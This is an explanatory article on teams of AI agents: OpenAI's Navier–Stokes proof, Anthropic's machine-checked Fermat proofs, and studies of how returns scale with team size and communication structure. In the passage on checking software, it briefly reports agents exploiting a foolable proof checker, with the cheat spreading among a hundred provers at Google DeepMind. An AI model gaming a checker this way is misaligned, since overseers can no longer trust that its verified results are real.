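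The Euler result supports Brown's view to some extent. Nearly 100 agents solved a famous open problem in about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with as many as 880,000 spent on Navier–Stokes, so the model could clearly do this kind of research without thousands of copies. But 100 agents are still a group, and Euler was the easier problem.

By contrast, OpenAI's statement that the successful group received consolidated insights suggests that the exchange mattered. But the statement shows only that the exchange came before the proof. To show that the exchange helped, OpenAI would also need to report how the groups without it fared. If Codex sent its prompts to every group, any successful group would have received them. The successful group may also have been the largest, or happened to be closest to a proof already. In theory, an exchange after a period of separate work should help on a problem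 like this, so OpenAI's account is plausible, but the run does not test it.

The Euler solution may have helped mainly by leading OpenAI to concentrate its agents on Navier–Stokes. Bubeck told reporters that the agents had solved Euler by totally different means from the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. But Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the one Buckmaster and Alpöge used. If so, the agents may have taken less of their final method from their Euler solution than the order of events suggests. People chose to concentrate on Navier–Stokes after seeing the Euler result, and that decision could still have been essential.

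Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had earlier developed a way to build a singularity from an infinite series of layers, each a smooth solution to the equations. Combining the layers required a force that was not smooth, so their results did not meet the prize conditions. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI and the pair of Buckmaster and Alpöge both relied heavily on this work and found ways to make the force smooth.

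Buckmaster and Alpöge had done so for the Euler equations and two related problems with publicly available models, including Claude and OpenAI's own. The trade site Forkast reported that the mathematician Terence Tao saw no fundamental obstacle to extending their approach to the full Navier–Stokes equations. This is probably the best outside evidence that the problem did not need 10,000 agents. But the work came from an experienced mathematician and a collaborator who spent about a year on it, so it is weak evidence of what a small group of agents could have done alone in four days.

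A proper test is now harder to run because OpenAI's proof is public. A new attempt would need a model with no training data from after 7 September and a stored copy of the web from before that date. Otherwise the agents could look up the answer.

### Where the proof stands

Mathematicians have good reason to believe that the theorem is true, because Lean accepted a proof of it. People still have to check that the statement in Lean matches the official problem. The Lean proof also doesn't show whether the argument in OpenAI's 166-page paper is correct.

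Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use a simple exercise to show how Lean can confirm a statement without confirming the original proof. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement about a polynomial and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof used the wrong factors, but the model replaced them with the correct ones, and Lean accepted the result.

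Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. For an estimate involving pressure, both the bound and the argument for it differ. They say the Lean code gives no assurance that the paper is right, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

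This also affects what one can credit to the large group. The 10,000 agents found the original argument, but Astra wrote the version that the computer checked, and may have repaired mistakes or replaced whole steps. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, from early November, calls the mismatch unlikely to be fatal, and Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs.

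The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet ruled on the result. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after the proof, the institute wrote that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called its evaluation process "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

Other mathematicians have started to build on the result. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) starts from OpenAI's solution and constructs a blowup close to any given smooth flow. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) cites particular sections and appendices of OpenAI's paper. Work that depends only on the theorem is fairly safe, but work that borrows from the written argument could inherit its mistakes. Two weeks after the announcement, however, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest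 problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians were learning little from the solution.

The proof also leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force, which many mathematicians consider the central question. Buckmaster and Alpöge now claim to have proved that it can, according to *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, a November article in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*. Their proof has not been officially recognized either.

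The two mathematicians are also in a dispute with OpenAI over credit. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Buckmaster questioned whether the company had pursued a direction it learned about from their work, and whether their private material in Codex had played a role. OpenAI recognises that their work on the Euler equations with an outside force came first, and denies having seen their work before its release. But it says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

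## Anthropic's two machine-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

OpenAI has disclosed little about how its 10,000 agents organised themselves. Anthropic has published more about two runs in which teams of agents with different structures reached almost the same goal. Both teams formalised a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer could check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents did this in 11 days in August 2026. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), also from Anthropic, reports that a later team of 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours.

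The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after spending a year repairing a gap that a reviewer had found in an earlier version. His proof works by contradiction. A solution to Fermat's equation would define an unusual curve, the Frey curve. Wiles's method shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. The method starts from the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, a result about the prime 3. Theorems by Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet then imply that the modular form would have to be of a kind that does not exist, so the equation has no solution.

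The agents therefore did not have to discover the argument. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant for the same formalisation said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. But the job was enormous, and people had expected it to take years, so it is a good test of how a large team organises its work.

### What Lean checks

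Both teams wrote their proofs in Lean, the language in which OpenAI's model later formalised the Navier–Stokes result. Lean accepts a step only if the proof justifies it from earlier results, which are themselves derived from a few axioms. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2k and 2m and shows that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). Lean requires a justification even for this equation, which a person would accept at a glance. An author can leave a gap by writing the placeholder "sorry", but Lean then flags every result that depends on it.

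An agent can therefore use another agent's theorem after reading only its statement, which may be a few lines long. This saves context. Because Lean has already checked the proof, it does not matter who wrote it or how confident they were, and a mistake in one agent's proof cannot spread to everything built on it.

Lean also lets agents work at the same time on steps that depend on each other. Suppose theorem T follows from A, and A follows from B. One agent can prove T assuming A, while another proves A from B and a third proves B. Together, their results form a complete proof of T. But if someone misstates A and the stated version is false, nobody can prove it, and the argument from A to T, though valid, doesn't establish T.

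As with the Navier–Stokes proof, people still have to check that the Lean statement matches the theorem. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website, launched in late November 2026, where people lend their AI agents to work on open problems. Some agents produced valid proofs of problems that someone had translated into Lean incorrectly.

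This danger is smaller for Fermat's theorem. Its statement is short and already exists in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. A program called a comparator confirmed that the statement in the August proof matched Mathlib's. The agents may have mistranslated some of the thousands of intermediate theorems, but this could not make the final result false. A mistranslated theorem either still helped to prove the final statement or was wasted work.

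The checking software can have faults too. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, a bug in Lean's core briefly caused it to accept a false "disproof" of another famous conjecture in summer 2026. Anthropic reduced this risk by having two independent external programs check the August proof. A checker that agents can fool is more dangerous in a large group because cheats can spread, and one of this kind spread among a hundred provers at Google DeepMind.

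### Dozens of agents and a shared graph

Anthropic reports that in its early attempts, the agents had some success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, adds that the agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. Lean could confirm that a proof was valid, but it did not keep a list of what remained to be done or who was working on it.

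The effort succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform for formalising mathematics that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia. Its main feature is a dependency graph, in which each point is a mathematical statement linked to the smaller statements that its proof uses. The links have a direction and never form a loop, so no theorem can be used, even indirectly, in its own proof.

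1. An agent posted a statement as a "card", Prove2Me's unit of work.
2. Other agents usually checked that the statement was true as written, which caught several false statements early.
3. If the statement was too hard to prove directly, any agent could split it into smaller ones, and the graph recorded the links.
4. Agents asked the graph which unproved statements were ready to work on and chose among them.
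5. When the platform accepted a proof, it marked the card as proved for everyone to see.

An agent that no longer had the project's history in its context could look up the project's current state in the graph. Each card also had a description in ordinary language, so agents could check whether a theorem already existed before trying to prove it. Prove2Me kept statements and proofs in separate files, which sped up checking and let many agents work without editing the same file.

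The graph is a shared store, so news could spread through it without messages. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, gives an example from the fifth day. At 9:40 p.m., the platform marked an important theorem by Mazur as proved. About three minutes later, three agents noted the result within 25 seconds of each other.

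Agents also corrected each other in ways that Lean could not. On the third day, one agent was planning a proof that relied on a false claim about certain functions. Another agent pointed out the mistake, and the first gave up its plan. Lean would have rejected the proof, but only after the agent had spent time trying to write it. On the fourth day, an agent checked another agent's estimate that a lemma would take a few days and found that the proof required Ribet's theorem, which was expected to take months.

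The team had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. On 17 August, the eleventh day, it proved Fermat's Last Theorem. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and has about 13 million lines of code, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib. The agents produced about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof.

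People wrote no mathematics during the run beyond the one-line statement of the goal, but they occasionally suggested priorities, such as Peng's instruction to get Mazur's theorem "done soon". The agents also built on earlier human work, adapting 106 files from two existing projects. One was an effort at Imperial College London to formalise the same theorem, and the agents followed its plan for the opening steps.

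The change from failure to success is fairly good evidence that Prove2Me helped, since the goal stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that the dependency graph in particular helped, because the platform also added search and faster checking. The successful run also had a head start from the failed attempts, whose code makes up about 7 percent of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof.

A smaller project suggests that Prove2Me can coordinate agents that share little besides the platform. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise a theorem about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes. The agents collaborated entirely through the platform and finished in three days.

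### A thousand agents and a database

For the later run, Anthropic removed Prove2Me and the researcher's guidance, and gave the agents general-purpose tools instead. The team had one lead and 999 helpers, all running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. Each agent could run commands and edit files on its own virtual machine, which had Lean and Mathlib but no internet access. Earlier runs had put all the agents on one shared machine. More than half of those with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, which could easily be mistaken for a breakdown in coordination.

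The agents shared their work through a Git repository, a standard tool for combining changes to code, and a Postgres database, which stores tables of information. In the repository, each agent worked on its own branch, or separate version of the code, and submitted finished proofs to the main branch, where an automatic grader checked them. The database can handle a thousand agents writing at once, so two helpers can avoid claiming the same task. The virtual machines had no other connections between them, so the lead's instructions had to reach the helpers through the repository or the database.

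Anthropic asked the agents to prove the final theorem and 59 intermediate statements. It gave them the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas that the August team had already proved. It told the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead. Martin writes that the agents received no other guidance on how to organise themselves.

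The most detailed description of what they did next comes from the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа*. In the first ten minutes, the lead created five tables in the database:

- one for assigning tasks
- one for publishing plans
- one for exchanging notes
- one for keeping track of subtasks
- one for recording finished work

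The lead then assigned the statements to groups of 16 or 17 agents, probably one group per statement, since 999 helpers divided by 60 statements is 16.65. An even split is a natural way to start when the lead doesn't know which statements are hard, but it puts as many agents on an easy lemma as on a major theorem.

After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements. The lead then postponed 47 statements that the helpers considered too difficult for the time available, and moved almost all the agents to the remaining ten. (These 47 statements are separate from the 47 lemmas that Anthropic supplied.) The team proved all ten in about 70 minutes and then returned to the harder ones. By then the helpers were increasingly creating and taking on subtasks without waiting for the lead.

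The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. One agent had earlier put the chance of finishing it at less than 1 percent. When the team had proved almost everything else, the lead sent about 750 helpers to work on it. They divided it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, by splitting any piece that was too large into smaller ones that agents could prove in parallel. They finished the theorem after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem 18 minutes later.

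The agents' estimates of difficulty were poor in both runs. On the morning of the fifth day in August, the team's shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, but the agents finished it that evening. In the later run, dropping the 47 statements for good would have made the project fail, but the lead only postponed them, so the helpers' pessimism did little harm. In Zollman's example of the medical researchers, by contrast, nobody returned to the better treatment after its disappointing early results.

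### What people designed and what the agents devised

The later run was partly designed and partly emergent.

| Part of the run | What Anthropic supplied | What the agents worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Division of the problem | 60 statements, with definitions and a one-sentence sketch | Thousands of smaller subtasks |
| Roles | One lead that assigns work, 999 helpers | Group sizes, and later helpers that chose their own tasks |
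| Shared records | A database and a Git repository | Five tables and their uses |
| Order of work | 19 automatic reminders to the lead of the time remaining | Which statements to postpone and when to return to them |
| Checking | Lean and the grader | The proofs to submit |

The 60 statements were a substantial piece of design because they formed the upper part of a dependency graph, the kind of structure that the August team had to build for itself on Prove2Me. The thousand agents still had to work out the lower levels, which took most of the 28.7 hours for Langlands–Tunnell. But they started with a list of precise milestones that could lead to the final theorem, so they did not have to find out which theorems they would need.

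The five tables are a clearer case of emergent coordination, because Anthropic supplied the database but did not tell the lead what to put in it. The idea was not new, since software teams have long used task lists and work logs, and the model had probably seen many examples in training. The lead's achievement was to recognise what the team needed and set it up before 999 helpers began to duplicate each other's work.

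At first the team resembled a star, with the helpers relying on a central lead that was probably a bottleneck. Once the helpers could record and claim subtasks in the database, they no longer needed the lead for each decision. The lead remained useful for large shifts, such as moving 750 helpers to one theorem. The team ended up working much like the August team, in which any agent could split a statement and choose what to do next.

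### Why the comparison does not isolate structure

The later team was about nine times as fast and used a third as many output tokens. Almost everything changed between the two projects, so these gains can't be attributed specifically to the thousand agents or their database.

| | August run | Thousand-agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
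| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Means of coordination | Prove2Me | Lead agent, database and Git |
| Material from earlier work | Mathlib and 106 adapted files | Mathlib, 60 statements, definitions and 47 proved lemmas |
| Guidance during the run | Occasional instructions from people | 19 automatic reminders |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | About 13 million | About 1.9 million |

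The newer model may have written better proofs and kept track of its work more easily, whatever structure it worked in. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the formalisation as an example of what the model can do and rounds the time to 30 hours. At the listed price of $40 per million output tokens, the thousand agents' output would cost about $80,000.

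The supplied lemmas also saved work, but it is hard to tell how much from their number, because a lemma near the bottom of the August graph might have taken an agent a few minutes, while one near the top could rest on thousands of other theorems. The definitions may have mattered as much, because later proofs must be able to use them, and a badly chosen one can mean rewriting everything that depends on it.

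Anthropic had also published the August proof online in September. The thousand agents could not download it from inside their virtual machines, but they may have remembered parts of it if it was in the model's training data.

The lengths of the two proofs suggest where the token savings came from. The later proof is one seventh as long but took a third as many tokens, so the agents used more than twice as many tokens per line. They saved tokens overall because they wrote a much shorter proof. A better model, a better choice of milestones and the supplied material could each explain the shorter proof. A larger number of agents would not obviously explain it, although it could explain part of the gain in speed.

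Anthropic could measure the effect of the structure by giving Fable 5.2 the same 60 statements and lemmas again, with either Prove2Me or the database and the same number of agents. A run without a lead would show whether the team needed one. Each version would need several attempts.

For now, the early failures in August are more informative about structure than the difference between 11 days and 28.7 hours. The agents in those failed attempts also worked towards a proof that Lean could check, but they lost track of what they had done and what remained. Both successful teams had a shared record of open and finished work, which Prove2Me provided in August and the lead set up for itself in the later run. The thousand-agent run shows that agents can have such a record without a specialised platform, at least when they have a strong model and a good list of milestones. The case for having a lead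 is weaker than the case for a shared record, since the August agents chose their own work from a graph, and the helpers in the later run eventually did much the same.

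## What adding more agents gains and costs

Anthropic's two Fermat teams differed in size, but also in their model, tools and starting material, so comparing them shows little about what the extra agents contributed. Researchers can learn more by giving one model the same task several times and changing only the number of agents. Even then, the result depends on what they hold fixed. A team can easily beat a single agent when both have the same deadline, but lose when both have the same total number of tokens. Ten agents with a two-hour deadline use about ten times as much computing power as one agent with that deadline. With a fixed token total, each of the ten gets only a tenth of the single agent's budget.

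### From one agent to a hundred

Anthropic varied the number of agents working together when it tested Claude Opus 5.5, a model it released in September 2026. According to Understanding AI, the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests of the model) shows the largest gain between one and ten agents and much smaller gains after that. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time, so adding agents beyond ten mostly produced the same result sooner.

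A curve of this shape can appear without any teamwork. Suppose one agent has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem. If ten such agents work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Another ninety agents can add at most 35 percentage points. To measure what communication contributes, researchers have to compare a team against an equal number of agents working independently.

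*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) makes this comparison on 12 long tasks, ranging from speeding up programs for graphics chips to formal mathematics. Each agent had 12 hours to improve its submission and could call a scorer to check its progress. For each task, the researchers ran about 100 agents independently and another 100 in ten teams of ten, all using the model Qwen3.8-27B. They compared the best score each arrangement could be expected to reach with a given budget. Averaged over the 12 tasks, the teams scored higher and kept improving for longer, and their lead grew with the budget.

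Extra attempts can't explain this lead, because both sides had the same number of agents. But the result supports communication within small teams, not one conversation among a hundred agents. It also comes from a fairly small model, and a stronger one might need teammates less or make better use of them.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares a larger team with independent agents in a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The team's 45 agents had identical instructions, ran on separate virtual machines, and coordinated through a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens (about 100,000 per flaw), while independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million (about 310,000 per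 flaw).

But the comparison was uneven. Anthropic assigned the independent agents to each project's core directories, while the team could search anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found were outside those directories. Within the core directories, the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per flaw. Much of the team's apparent advantage may therefore come from its freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find.

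Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so an operator who wants to find as many as possible would benefit from running both. The team also kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, and its agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. But the results depended heavily on the model, and the agents found only 41 flaws when Anthropic ran the coordinated search with Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Mythos Preview.

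### What a team costs

A team of agents can produce better work than a single agent and still not be worth the extra money and time. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), agents received a program they could run but not inspect, along with its documentation, and had to write a new program that behaved the same way. Teams made up entirely of strong agents did better than a single agent, but they cost three to seven times as much and usually took longer.

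Here the extra agents improved the result but slowed the work down. One likely reason for the slowdown is that a team has to combine its parts into a single program at the end, and each agent knows only some of them. An agent working alone doesn't have this problem, although it has to do everything in sequence.

The number of agents also predicted cost poorly. A mixed team of 17 agents came within 1.4 points of a team of five strong agents and cost 70 percent less. How a team used its computing power mattered more than how many agents it had.

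Comparisons with an equal budget give conflicting results. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) tested agents on writing GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one kind of calculation on a graphics chip. Existing coding agents tended to get stuck on solutions that small changes couldn't improve. The paper's system adds a supervisor that works out why progress has stopped and reorganises the team, using a stored record of what earlier teams tried. It consistently beat the existing agents with the same number of tokens. With a larger budget, it wrote a kernel that was on average 1.2 times as fast as one in production use. The kernel was faster on 36 of 47 workloads and slightly slower on the other 11.

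By contrast, *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found no benefit from using a team of agents on 134 test tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The team had a planner, an executor, and a critic. The researchers left the underlying model unchanged and used an automatic search to improve the agents' instructions. This raised the success rate by 9.7 percentage points for a single agent and by 11.2 points for the team. The 1.5-point difference is two tasks and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). In another comparison, the team got as many practice attempts as the single agent, which gave it two to three times as much computing power. Both then succeeded on 73.9 percent of the tasks.

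Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. An agent moving an object around a simulated kitchen has little work to hand over and seldom needs a new approach. Optimising a kernel takes much longer, and an agent can measure the effect of each change, so it can detect when progress has stalled. *Evolving Agent Teams* compares whole systems, though, so its result is good evidence for the system but weaker evidence that having several agents helps. A single agent with the same stored record might have done nearly as well.

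### Why extra agents get in each other's way

Agents searching for security flaws hardly depend on one another, since one agent's oversight does not undermine another's discovery. Agents writing a large program together depend on one another more. To study this, Anthropic told teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the teams had a forum and a code repository. To change the shared code, an agent submitted a "pull request", which took effect only once it was merged into the main version.

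Larger teams merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the decline was steep for the older models. With 80 agents, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876, but they closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Judged only by their activity, these teams would have seemed very productive.

Newer models merged most of their pull requests, but some did so because their agents hardly worked together. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files, so there was little chance of conflict. Only Claude Sonnet 5 merged a high proportion of its pull requests while its agents shared a substantial amount of work. The same team size can therefore cause a lot of friction with one model and little with another. Anthropic also tried assigning roles to the agents, or putting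 one of them in charge as chief executive, but neither made much difference.

All the teams produced bad games, which did not run at human speed and had baffling interfaces. The merge rate therefore measures how well agents avoid obstructing each other, not the quality of what they build.

Duplication wastes work too. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents started a branch of the code under the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents may also compete for a limited resource. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

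Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* gives a lighter example of overhead. Researchers at Y Combinator and Olam Labs gave 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents three hours to build a civilisation in the video game Minecraft. Four of the agents spent 11 minutes each, or 44 agent-minutes in total, appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat, a job that a single agent could have done in seconds.

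The researchers said they had noticed similar habits in coding agents. But Tom's Hardware reports no comparison with a team of five or ten, so we can't conclude from the trial that group size caused the bureaucracy. Zombies killed many of the agents on the first night, which may better explain why the agents abandoned ambitious projects.

### The parallelisation exponent

The parallelisation exponent λ sums up this friction in one number. Because useful output grows as N^λ, a team of N agents compares with a single agent as follows:

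- the team finishes the task N^λ times as fast
- it does N^(1−λ) times as much work in total, because N agents each work for 1/N^λ of the original time

When λ = 0, extra agents add nothing. When λ is negative, they do harm, for example by blocking a resource everyone needs.

To estimate λ, one can measure how long two teams of different sizes take to reach the same result. If N₁ agents take time T₁ and a larger team of N₂ agents takes T₂, then

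λ = log(T₁ / T₂) / log(N₂ / N₁)

For example, if ten agents take two hours and a hundred agents take half an hour, a team ten times as large is four times as fast, and λ = log 4 / log 10 ≈ 0.6.

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, puts the exponent between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, according to Understanding AI. He notes that this range is close to economists' estimates for teams of people. The table shows what these values mean for two team sizes, relative to one agent.

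| λ | Speed of 100 agents | Total work of 100 agents | Speed of 10,000 agents | Total work of 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | 10 times | 100 times | 100 times |
| 0.6 | 16 times | 6 times | 250 times | 40 times |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 4 times | 630 times | 16 times |

If a task would occupy one agent for 1,000 hours and λ = 0.6, a hundred agents would finish it in about 63 hours and use about 6,300 agent-hours. Ten thousand agents would finish in about four hours but use almost 40,000 agent-hours. Each doubling of the team makes it about 52 percent faster and raises the total agent-hours by about 32 percent. If the operator can wait, one agent always uses the fewest agent-hours as long as λ is below 1.

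Ord's range leaves more uncertainty as the number of agents grows. For 100 agents, it gives a speed-up of between 10 and 25 times. For 10,000, the speed-up at the top of the range is more than six times that at the bottom. These figures assume that λ stays the same at every team size, which it may not.

Suppose 1 percent of a task must be done in sequence and agents can divide the rest perfectly. A hundred agents then work about 50 times as fast as one, which corresponds to λ ≈ 0.85. Extending that exponent to 10,000 agents predicts a speed-up of about 2,500. The actual speed-up is only 99, because the sequential part still takes a hundredth of the original time. An exponent measured on small teams can therefore greatly overstate the speed-up from a very large one.

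The exponent also depends on the task and the model. It should be close to 1 when agents search separate pieces of code for flaws, and much lower when they all edit the same program. It may rise as developers get better at training agents to work together. Ord's range is therefore a reasonable guide to how one model behaved, but it is not a constant for all populations of agents.

### Speed or capability

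The calculations above assume that a single agent would eventually finish the task, so a team only saves time. If the agent would instead stop improving at a level below the team's, however long it worked, then the team has a capability that the agent lacks.

Researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, published evidence of such a capability on 17 September 2026. Understanding AI reports that their teams of agents scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had ample time and resources. On one task, only the team finished. The advantage was largest on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way. These are only a few examples, and a single agent that failed to finish might have succeeded on another attempt or with better notes.

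This result is compatible with Anthropic's, because the Microsoft and Berkeley researchers compared one agent with a team, while Anthropic found that 10 or 30 agents could catch up with 100. The first few teammates may provide something a single agent lacks, such as a fresh context or a second opinion, while the hundredth may mainly save time. OpenAI's Noam Brown, who gave the model most of the credit for the Navier–Stokes proof, also seems to doubt that the gains continue indefinitely as teams grow.

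Ramez Naam, a futurist, makes a stronger case against large teams in a post on the blog Noahpinion. He accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but argues that on harder problems the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly and may stop altogether.

Naam distinguishes several kinds of diminishing returns. Under a power law, output still grows steadily, but doubling it takes 4 times the input with an exponent of 0.5, 32 times with 0.2, and 1,024 times with 0.1. Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same number of points to a score. Under even weaker returns, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. He thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse, although he wishes there were more data and expects to revise his view.

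Naam's curves and Ord's exponent measure different things. A team may reach a given score 16 times as fast as one agent and still end up with almost the same score. Scores can also give a misleading picture of saturation. On a test with a maximum of 100 points, scores have to level off near the top, and the last few points may come from problems that matter more than all the others.

The disagreement matters most for AI research, because some people expect AI agents to design better AI agents in an accelerating loop. Naam says that in Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth's illustrative model of this loop, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers, which means λ = 1. Alan Chan and colleagues (2026) assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which implies an exponent of about 1.4. Both figures are assumptions rather than measurements of agent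 teams, and are well above Ord's range.

The form of the returns matters. Suppose, for example, that a company's hardware stays the same, that each doubling of software efficiency lets it run twice as many agents, and that each doubling takes 20 percent more research than the last.

With λ = 0.5, twice as many agents do 41 percent more research. Research output grows faster than the difficulty, so if the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, the next two take about 0.85 and 0.72 months. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of the agents adds only a fixed amount of output, say a tenth of the original. The next two doublings of efficiency then take about 1.09 and 1.2 months, so the loop slows down. The example ignores the computing power that experiments need, which would slow both cases.

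Naam also cites figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose by only 60 percent. If experiments grew as a power of token use, the exponent would be about 0.1. But token use does not show how many agents were running, and the company may have used many of the tokens for larger experiments or other work. The figures therefore do not measure λ, though they are a good reason not to equate activity with progress.

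In reply to the general argument, Understanding AI says that speed can sometimes turn into capability. Running more experiments in a month doesn't make the agents more intelligent, but it may produce a more intelligent model. This requires a reliable way to tell which experiments succeeded. For example, if agents can measure a kernel's speed after each change, they can keep the improvements and build on them, so a faster team has a better kernel by the deadline. If nobody can judge an idea until months later, producing a thousand ideas a day is much less useful.

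Naam says parallel agents can help search through the possible settings of an AI system but seem much less useful for finding the new concepts he thinks a self-sustaining loop would need. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a large team can contribute to original work, but not that one was necessary.

Experiments also take time to run, no matter how many agents are available. Brown does not expect teams of agents to speed up AI research a hundredfold any time soon, though he does not rule out a threefold gain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the company's internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

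## Which communication structure suits which task

The gain from adding agents depends on which agents can exchange information, and the best arrangement differs from task to task. Researchers study this by keeping the model and task fixed and changing only how the agents communicate.

### One task in a star and in a chain

Suppose five agents each hold part of a long list and must all report the largest number in the whole list. The largest numbers in their parts are 12, 47, 8, 31 and 25.

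In a star, the agent holding 12 sits in the middle. The other four send it their largest numbers, it compares all five, and it sends 47 back to each of them. This takes two steps and eight messages.

In a chain, messages run in both directions at once. The first agent sends 12 to the second, whose own number is 47. The second sends 47 to the third, and the agents pass it along until it reaches the fifth. Meanwhile, the fifth sends 25 to the fourth, which sends 31 to the third, and messages continue down the chain until the first agent receives 47 from the second. Every agent knows the largest number after four steps, and the chain also needs eight messages.

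With N agents, both structures need 2(N − 1) messages, but the star always takes two steps while the chain takes N − 1. For 20 agents, the figures are:

| Structure | Steps | Messages | Most messages one agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 38 | 19 |
| Chain | 19 | 38 | 2 |
| Full connection | 1 | 380 | 19 |

The star works well here because each agent can reduce its share of the list to one number. The same is true of adding up, counting and voting. Sorting is harder because every number has to appear in the answer. The central agent would have to read the entire list and do most of the sorting itself.

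The best structure for a task depends largely on how much work each agent can do before it hears from the others. If each agent must scramble the previous agent's result together with its own data, the second agent can't start until the first has finished. A chain fits this task, but five agents in a chain are no faster than one agent working alone. Agents computing running totals can do more of the work at the same time, even though each needs the sum of everything before its part of the list. They first add up their own parts and send the subtotals to a central agent, which tells each of them what total to start from. A star therefore handles this task in two steps.

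### Thirty tasks with divided data

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 agents on 30 tasks in which each agent received an equal share of the data. A team fully succeeded only if every agent submitted the correct answer. Ten tasks required combining a result from each agent, such as finding a maximum. Ten depended mainly on neighbouring shares, such as computing running totals, and ten required mixing all the data, such as sorting.

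The experiment varied whether agents communicated by direct messages, by broadcasts to everyone, or through shared files. The agents chose what to send and whom to contact, so they formed their own communication graphs. The table shows the average percentage of agents that submitted the correct answer.

| Model | Direct messages | Broadcasts | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.9 | 40.4 | 31.5 |
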